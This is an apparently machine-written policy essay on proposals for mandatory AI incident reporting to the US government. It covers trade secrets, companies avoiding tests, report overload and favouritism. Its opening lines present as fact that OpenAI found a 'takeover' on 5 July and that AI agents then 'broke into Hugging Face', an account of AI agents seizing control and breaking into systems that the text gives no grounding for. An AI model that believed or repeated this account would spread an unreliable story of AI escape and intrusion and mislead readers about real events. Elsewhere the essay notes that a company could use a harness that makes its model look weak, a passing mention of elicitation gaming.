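The takeover OpenAI found on 5 July was an unmistakable sign. A report on 8 July would have given officials three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is too little time for an investigation, but officials could have called OpenAI to ask why it had restarted the tests the day before the report.

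### Secrets

Companies fear that the government will leak what they report. O'Brien and colleagues would reduce that risk by keeping training methods out of the reports and exempting trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. IFP adds that leading companies in the United States and China probably already know most of the general technical measures, though it would keep some new breakthroughs out of public reports. Companies aren't perfectly secure either, as the leaked draft about Mythos showed.

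These replies address trade secrets fairly well, but not the risk of revealing that a capability exists, which is useful to an attacker even without details. Defenders can't act on a report without revealing some of it, as the NSA found with encryption in December. A coordinator that sent every report to a dozen agencies would increase this risk, so the most dangerous findings may need to go to far fewer people than the scheme's standard working groups include.

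### Tests that companies don't run

A company that must report what it finds can avoid reporting by not testing its models. Legal risk can discourage even honest testers. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information might commit a crime just by receiving it, although it is unclear how the law applies to AI.

Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, protecting companies from regulatory liability for what they report, and punishing those that fail to report. They would also let companies combine and anonymise reports so that no company suffers for having looked carefully for risks. Anonymity would make the reports less useful for early warning, though, because an official who doesn't know which company has the model can't contact that company.

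Minimum requirements only partly answer this objection. They would stop a company from skipping the obvious tests, but they can't cover a skill nobody has thought of, and a company could meet them with a harness that makes its model look weak. An inspector who understood elicitation might notice such a harness, but deadlines and penalties wouldn't reveal it.

### More reports than readers

A company that faces penalties for silence may report everything. O'Brien and colleagues cite the American hotline for child abuse images, which has struggled to handle the reports it gets. They expect their proposed coordinator to receive between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, and would give it 15 staff and $8 million. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle about one every four working days, which seems manageable.

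But that estimate dates from 2024 and assumes five to ten companies testing about once a quarter. Companies now test many intermediate versions, and a wide definition of an incident would add near misses from huge numbers of automated runs. Standard forms would help, as would a marker that gives priority to reports from known evaluators. Letting officials drop categories by regulation is probably the best remedy, because they can then start with a wide definition and narrow it once they know which categories are useless.

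Finding people who can judge the reports is harder. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget, and 184 staff. CISA, the proposed lead agency for hacking, is also short of staff. Until Congress pays for more experts, a new reporting duty could produce warnings that nobody reads properly. The government could hire outside evaluators in the meantime, but the good ones often work for the developers too.

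### Favourites

Private reporting gives officials wide discretion to treat companies differently, a worry that Anthropic's dispute with the White House in June has already raised. Companies with a seat on a weekly council could also gain influence, because they would help decide which dangers the government took seriously while smaller developers and critics had no seat.

Arnold and Llerena observe that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose most attract the most scrutiny. A legal duty that applied to all companies would be fairer because it would spread the scrutiny more evenly. O'Brien and colleagues also want the coordinator to have enough funding and staff to stay independent of any one party. IFP wants CAISI to have a direct line to senior officials, which would speed up warnings but also bring the experts closer to politics.

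None of the proposals explains how outsiders would detect unequal treatment when both the reports and the responses are secret. Congress could require the coordinator to publish how long it took to act on each company's reports, but not their contents. Even that might reveal too much in a field with so few companies, because rivals and foreign governments would learn from a sudden burst of activity which developer to look at.
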